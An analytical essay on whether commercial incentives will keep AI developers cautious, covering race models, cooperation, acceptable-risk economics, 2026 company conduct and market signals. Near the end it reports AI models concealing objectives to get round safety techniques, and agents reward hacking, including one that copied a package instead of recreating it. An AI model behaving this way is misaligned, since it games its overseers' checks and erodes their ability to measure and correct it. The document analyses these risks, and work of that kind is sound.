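A race is a competition in which each developer gains by moving sooner, even if all would be safer moving later. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI.

The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster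 if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). Teams therefore cut more corners when there are more of them, when they are more hostile to each other, and when µ is low, which means that cutting corners matters more than skill.

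If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for their weakness. If all the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest always wins. It is only as careful as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake it by cutting corners, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. With hostility (*e*) at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the hostility would raise the safety level to 0.6, and a team with a big enough lead takes no risk.

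Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception in the table is when hostility is low and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

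The risk is also higher when teams know how capable they or their rivals are than when they are completely ignorant of both. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. AI companies now publish test scores for each new model, which puts them closer to the last column.

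The bottom rows matter most for the incentive argument. Someone who wants to live should consider a rival's success much less bad than extinction, so a low value of *e* is more realistic than a high one. For five teams that know each other's capabilities, cutting hostility from 1 to 0.1 reduces the danger from 67% to 12%. The wish to survive makes teams more careful, as premise 3 suggests, but it still leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance of disaster even when every team would much rather see a rival win than see everyone die.

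These percentages depend on an invented value of µ and a very simple picture of the industry, so they are not forecasts. The model has one race, with one winner and no second chance. It has no customers or regulators, and the teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds.

### Reputation, repeated dealings and agreements

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, over many product launches, and can restrain each other. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) agree that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, but they think companies can often solve this problem. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

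Askell and colleagues begin by questioning how much a company gains by being first. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear, and these advantages sometimes outweigh those of going first. Companies may also have to keep working to stay ahead, with no point at which one of them has won. Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products.

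They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other to cooperate, gain a lot when everyone does, lose a lot when nobody does, lose little by cooperating when others don't, and gain little by cheating on others who cooperate.

In the payoff table above, trust alone would not stop a company from proceeding, because it does better by proceeding even when its rival is certain to hold back. But suppose the two companies had promised each other to hold back, and that breaking the promise while the other kept it would reduce a company's payoff by 4 through lost customers and reputation. Its payoff from proceeding alone would fall from 2 to −2. It would then do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than about 52% likely to do the same. A penalty combined with moderate trust can therefore keep a company from proceeding, even when neither would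 be enough alone.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can penalize one that breaks an agreement. Suppose two companies agree on a safety standard that is worth 3 a year to each of them. Either could get 5 in one year by breaking it, but the agreement would then collapse and both would get only 1 a year afterwards. The outcome depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a company values a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. It is higher for more patient companies. At 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total and breaking it is worth 14, so both keep it.

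The result changes if the companies' dealings might end soon. Suppose there is an even chance each year that one company will pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. That halves the value of next year's payoffs, so the effective discount factor falls to 0.45. Keeping the agreement is now worth about 5.5 and breaking it about 5.8. Askell and colleagues make the same point without numbers: if AI progresses very fast, development may be more like a game played once, which gives companies less reason to cooperate. The argument from repeated dealings is therefore weakest shortly before someone expects to build a system that would settle the contest, which is also when the danger is greatest.

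Companies also need to know whether others are keeping an agreement. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies explain their decisions about releasing models, let outsiders visit their laboratories and pay people who find flaws in their systems. They suggest doing this gradually, so that no company has to reveal everything first. They note that some opponents of strict rules on autonomous weapons argue that compliance would be hard to monitor. Even honest companies could disagree about whether one of them had broken a vague promise to develop AI responsibly.

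This advice need not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because companies could share some kinds of information and not others. An inspector could confirm that a company had run the safety tests it promised without revealing how capable its next model was. That would give rivals more reason to trust the company, and it wouldn't give them a new reason to rush.

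Two American industries have tried to regulate themselves. Chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose real penalties.

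Miller would go further and let the leading AI companies collude to slow down, which competition law normally forbids. He admits that they might become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world. A reader pointed out that each member of such a cartel would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Askell and colleagues want a narrower agreement, in which companies commit to a minimum level of safety but keep competing on everything else, as competition law requires.

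Askell and colleagues mostly analyse companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this, but use it as a worst case because other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, will usually favour caution. This is a fair point in support of premise 3. However, they also warn that a company may neglect safety unintentionally because it has misjudged the consequences; good motives would not correct that mistake.

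### How much risk a society should accept

A developer that accepts some risk of extinction isn't necessarily acting against the public interest. If AI could cure most diseases and make everyone rich, people might sensibly accept some risk too. Economists have tried to calculate how much, using models in which a planner counts everyone's welfare. They assume the size of the risk, so their results can't show whether AI is dangerous.

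In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts with an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". To compare deaths with money, he uses the value that American policymakers put on safety, which works out at about $250,000 for a year of life, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6). Growth adds 10%, so a planner weighing the two would run the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and the planner would never switch it on.

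As people become richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them and extra money becomes less valuable. The planner switches the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, well-being cannot rise above a certain level, however rich people become. The planner then stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction.

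Jones then considers a single gamble, in which the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. His model gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and life expectancy doubled to 200 | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones finds the results for low risk aversion unappealing and prefers a coefficient above 1, which is common in the economics literature. On that assumption, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then accepting a chance of death from AI in return for a lower chance of death from other causes. His model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider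 extinction worse, and accounting for that would lower all the acceptable levels of risk.

The larger the benefits of AI, the more danger a sensible person will accept, so a developer's willingness to go ahead is poor evidence that the danger is small. If AI really would double people's lifespans, for example, a 10% chance of extinction might be worth accepting. An optimist can use these results to defend AI companies that take risks, but that defence does not support the incentive argument, which claims that extinction is unlikely.

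Jones also finds in the model that people with little money have more reason to gamble on AI than rich people, who already live well and have more to lose. By that logic, the billionaires who run AI companies should be among the most cautious people, which would support premise 3. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suspect instead that the few people who will decide have an exceptionally low aversion to such risks, judging by the public appearances and careers of political leaders and AI executives. They think these people may also feel forced into the gamble by competitors or foreign powers.

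Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter limits than Jones. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. The planner would then accept at most a 0.28% immediate risk of extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would go ahead only if people had at least 196 years of rapid growth first. With a coefficient of 1, the highest acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%.

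Much of this strictness comes from how the model measures well-being. Well-being is zero, the same as death, when consumption falls to a minimum, and the results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. People in the model therefore already have nearly all the well-being that money can provide, so growth can add almost nothing. At a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with the six times that Jones takes from American policy. If people started at 100 times the minimum instead, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 6%, so the 0.28% figure deserves little weight. Jones's range of about 2% to 5% for faster growth alone has a firmer basis, because it starts from what governments will pay to save lives.

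In both calculations, the planner has an all-or-nothing choice, but a planner could also wait. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay until research has made the AI safer, and to apply his limits only once further research can't reduce the risk. A planner with no competitors loses only time by waiting, but a company in a race may lose the whole market.

The planner could also pay for the research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the rough calculation behind the 5% of GDP that Gans quoted. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Jones spreads this cost over two decades, which brings it to roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around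 0.3%.

His full model allows for the spending not reducing the risk much. In the main case, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, at most half of which is avoidable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

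Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different ones. The right amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending would hardly reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his main case, he would recommend none.

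One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. A company that spent a tenth of that on safety would bear the whole cost, while nearly all the benefit would go to others, including its rivals. Jones writes that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities", and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

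## What AI companies have done when safety and profit conflict

One way to test premise 3, that a developer who foresees a grave risk will hold back, is to look at what AI companies have done when caution meant giving something up. No company has yet faced a clear choice between its profits and human survival. The conflicts so far have been over smaller things, such as a government customer, a few points on a test or a lead of a few weeks over rivals. These cases can show whether companies ever hold back and roughly how much they will give up to do so. They are weak evidence about much larger sacrifices, because a company that gives up a small advantage for safety might not give up a large one.

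Outsiders also can't see what a company believes. If it carries on, it may be reckless or it may sincerely think the risk is small, and only recklessness counts against premise 3. So what companies and their leaders have written about the danger matters, as well as what they have done.

### Safety promises and their exceptions

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks. These list dangerous abilities a new model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will put in place before training or releasing such a model. If premise 3 is right, companies should keep these promises even when they become expensive.

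Some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, tell the public, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the existing danger.

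This is the same calculation that leads a developer to join a race when a rival will go ahead anyway. It may be correct for each company, but it becomes dangerous when several rely on it. One careless developer could give all the others grounds to drop their original standards, and each could truthfully say that it added little to the risk.

Anthropic has also weakened its central promise. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A new version, adopted in February 2026, no longer required it to pause if its competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic now promised a delay only if it was leading the race and also thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition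 makes sense because a pause by the leader gives more extra time than a pause by the company in third place. But the promise lapses if Anthropic falls behind, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners on safety.

### What companies gave up in 2026

In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. Nolan reported that the company warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay or decide against purchases.

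This is probably the most expensive stand an AI company has taken on principle, and it is hard to explain if companies care only about profit. But the dispute was about what a customer could do with a finished model, and Anthropic continued to build more powerful models.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. In December, the model still ranked first among publicly downloadable models on a general index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

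Companies have also made voluntary commitments together, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

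A joint agreement removes one obstacle to caution, because signatories that all keep it do not fall behind one another. Auditors could also give each company some assurance that its rivals were keeping their promises. But safety teams and auditors cost little compared with giving up a lead, and the deadlines have not yet passed. So far, the agreement shows what companies will sign, but not whether they will keep their promises or give up a lead for safety.

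In the clearest case of a company slowing down for safety, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

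In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The delay is relevant to premise 3, which is about foresight, because no incident had prompted it. Amodei also says Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

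Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is poor evidence about why people bought the shares, but it suggests that a company can announce a delay without investors abandoning it. Investors may also have thought the delay would cost Anthropic very little, because it could keep selling its existing models and continue its research.

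### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working during the delay.

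Anthropic's other experiment may have a larger effect. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

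Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence. Their results and Lifland's are:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
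| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it is repeated for each new model. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one group's view of how AI progresses, and Lifland says his are highly uncertain. The figures also assume that the company keeps up the waits throughout, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

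In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. But a 14-day wait would add only about a tenth of a year, on Gould and Bostock's estimate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 85.

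However, the benefit could be far greater than two or three days would suggest if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. The company gives up some capabilities research for as long as that move lasts.

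The six-week delay also seems longer to companies in the race than to outsiders. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up half of it. A company can therefore make a serious sacrifice by its own standards and still give everyone else very little extra time. Premise 3 is correct that some developers will hold back, but the incentive argument works only if they hold back enough.

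### Competition as a reason not to stop

In September, Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. He called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). If all three meant it, the heads of three competing companies would have preferred to slow down but kept racing, much like the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

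Two months earlier, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies had described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together, but did not ask their employers to stop.

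Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. The company was preparing to sell shares and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. A leading company benefits from rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up, but it is also best placed to slow down safely, so Anthropic's lead does not show whether the proposal was sincere. The delay in November is better evidence of sincerity because it gave rivals a chance to catch up.

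Competition is only part of Amodei's case against stopping altogether. In his November essay he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Without competitors he might go more slowly, but the last two reasons for continuing would remain. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

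That promise is close to a statement of premise 3, and it depends on what Anthropic believes. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. By the formula for a single developer, someone who accepts a 10% risk minds a disaster at most nine times as much as they value success, or three times for a 25% risk. It would be unfair to apply this directly to Amodei, because his estimate covers the whole world's AI and he thinks Anthropic's existence makes the total risk smaller. He also rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed, because he thinks careful developers can change it.

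Amodei says Anthropic is supposed to do this through a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good employees and its rivals copy the practice to compete for them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This market incentive for safety can work without an accident or lawsuit. It works best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost rivals little to copy.

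Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own standards are woefully inadequate. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not.

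Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time developers need. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland therefore thinks that even an American company willing to slow down until China caught up could not solve the problem, so he wants companies to pause research while governments negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, a developer could satisfy premise 3 as fully as its competitive position allowed and still fail to prevent extinction.

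### Employees who left or lost their jobs

Employees can restrain a company from inside if they stay and managers listen to them. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation helped bring the subject into mainstream politics, had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to *The State of AI*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead. This criticism is more precise than the accusation of gambling with people's lives, and it matches what Anthropic's managers say about competition.

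By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three committed a "breach of trust" by breaking its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR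 was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, and a researcher could break a rule for the sake of safety. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach in another department the same way. But if the remaining researchers have become more reluctant to talk to evaluators, that would be bad for safety whatever the reason for the dismissals.

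The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice and Amodei's race to the top both depend on companies needing talented people. If enough of them refused to work for a careless company, being careless would hurt its business. But if only the most worried employees left, the company might replace them with less worried people of similar ability.

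This is a problem for premise 3 even if nobody at these companies is reckless. People who think the danger is too great to continue tend to resign or never apply, so decisions are left to those who think it acceptable. A rule that developers stop when they foresee a grave risk then offers little protection. Suppose ten equally able people estimated a project's risk at between 1% and 50%, and everyone whose estimate exceeded 10% declined to take part. The project would go ahead under people who sincerely believed it was fairly safe, even if the average of all ten estimates was much higher than theirs.

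### What Anthropic told its investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to describe its risks in a legal document. In September, Semafor asked how the company's lawyers would describe the possibility of ending civilisation (*How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). The risk section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which appeared on 26 October, is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the document Meta issued before its own share sale (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

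The warning about existential risk was the most striking, and Anthropic acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. Anthropic also gave a more specific warning about oversight. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and they have become better at getting round some safety techniques by concealing their objectives or behaviour. As a result, Nolan reports, Anthropic said that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline". This admission may matter more for premise 3 than the mention of existential risk, because a developer can't hold back from a danger it can no longer measure.

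Companies may list a risk in a prospectus without considering it likely. Shareholders can sue if a company leaves out something important, so lawyers tend to include remote possibilities. Readers therefore can't infer from Anthropic's warnings whether its managers put the probability of extinction at 1% or 20%. But the warnings do rule out defending premise 3 by arguing that AI companies carry on only because the possibility of extinction has not occurred to them.

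The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record. The sale is not evidence that the buyers thought extinction unlikely, because extinction would have wiped out every other investment too. An ordinary investor could not have reduced the danger much by refusing to buy, because somebody else would have bought the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and suggests that AI companies be required to publish a second document for the public.

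Selling shares may make it harder for a company to slow down later. Anthropic told investors that its success depended largely on having the most capable AI. It also has about $750 billion in computing commitments, according to Mills, and some of these require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company that owes such payments can survive a six-week delay much more easily than a two-year one.

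Anthropic has some unusual protection against this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most other matters, so outside investors can't easily force the company to speed up. It also has plenty of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

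These arrangements allow Anthropic to put safety before profit but don't require it to. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, without a particular focus on AI safety, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. This was too pessimistic, because a month later the company delayed a model on its own. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic's business plan depended on using AI to improve AI, since it told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. That dependence helps explain why the delay was short and why research continued during it.

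### What interest rates can reveal about extinction

Interest rates may be a better guide to the risk of extinction than share prices, because people who expect to die can spend their money now instead of saving it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using interest rates to infer what investors expect from transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

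People have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to persuade them to lend. Expecting AI to go very well or very badly should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, on loans that last for decades.

In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

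where *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and *γ* is the coefficient of risk aversion that Jones used. Suppose that *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and people expect growth of 2% a year with no chance of extinction. The interest rate is then 3%. If they became certain that growth would rise to 30%, which is how Chow and colleagues define success with transformative AI, the rate would be 31%.

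Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They thought that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

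The first explanation would be good news about the risk of extinction in the near future, but it would not support the incentive argument. Investors may expect no disaster simply because they think powerful AI is a long way off, and they could think that without believing the profit motive will keep it safe once it arrives.

The test is also much less sensitive to extinction than to growth. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade equals slightly over 1% a year. If every investor agreed with him and expected no change in growth, the rate in the example would rise from 3% to just over 4%. Inflation or government borrowing can move interest rates that much, so nobody could confidently identify AI's effect. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't consider extinction nearly certain or explosive growth certain, but they are compatible with a chance of extinction that most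 people would find appalling.

Investors who fear extinction have little chance to profit from being right. They could bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if other investors become worried before the disaster happens. Normally, people who spot a mistake in the market correct it by trading on it, but here they have only a weak incentive to trade.

Later research has questioned whether AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that different kinds of economic growth could affect saving differently. People might save less if they expect cheaper versions of what they already buy, but more if they expect an expensive treatment that adds decades to their lives.

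The economist Caleb Maresca found that expecting transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise before any breakthrough. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth accelerates from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, because people no longer share equally in the growth. If AI replaces most human labour, owners of shares may become rich while people who depend on wages expect to become poorer and want safe savings. Their demand for bonds pushes rates down.

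Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple theory, impressive new models should have raised them. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. They still found the fall when they left out any one, two or three releases.

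Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that an average AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. It would be strange if investors thought extinction less likely each time AI advanced faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

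Researchers conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, since news about it moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with AI companies. That weakens the claim that investors have ignored the subject. But the fall in rates after such news could come from lower fears of extinction, fears of losing wages or confidence in the government's finances, so no one can yet tell from bond prices how likely investors think extinction is.

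## How a system built for profit can acquire other goals

Customers, investors and developers may all want humanity to survive, but this protects people only if AI systems behave as their developers want. Premise 4 of the incentive argument is that they will. A thermostat's maker can be fairly sure how it will behave because an engineer writes the rule that turns the heating on, but nobody writes such rules for a modern AI model. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that engineers design how the system learns and do not directly design its behaviour.

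A language model is a very large set of numbers. In pretraining, a program adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model predicts text well. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a piece of software, and a person, an automatic test or another model scores each attempt. The program then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

The company's wish to make money, or to stay alive, affects training only through the people who choose the data and the graders. If two habits earn the same score, nothing in the score favours the one the company intended. Misalignment can therefore arise because the reward measures the wrong thing, or because the model learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it later.

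### When the reward measures the wrong thing

About ten years ago, an AI agent learned to play a boat-racing game in which it earned points for hitting targets. It kept hitting the same targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses this as an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a recent and more serious case, an agent assigned to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original instead, submitted the copy and received a high reward.

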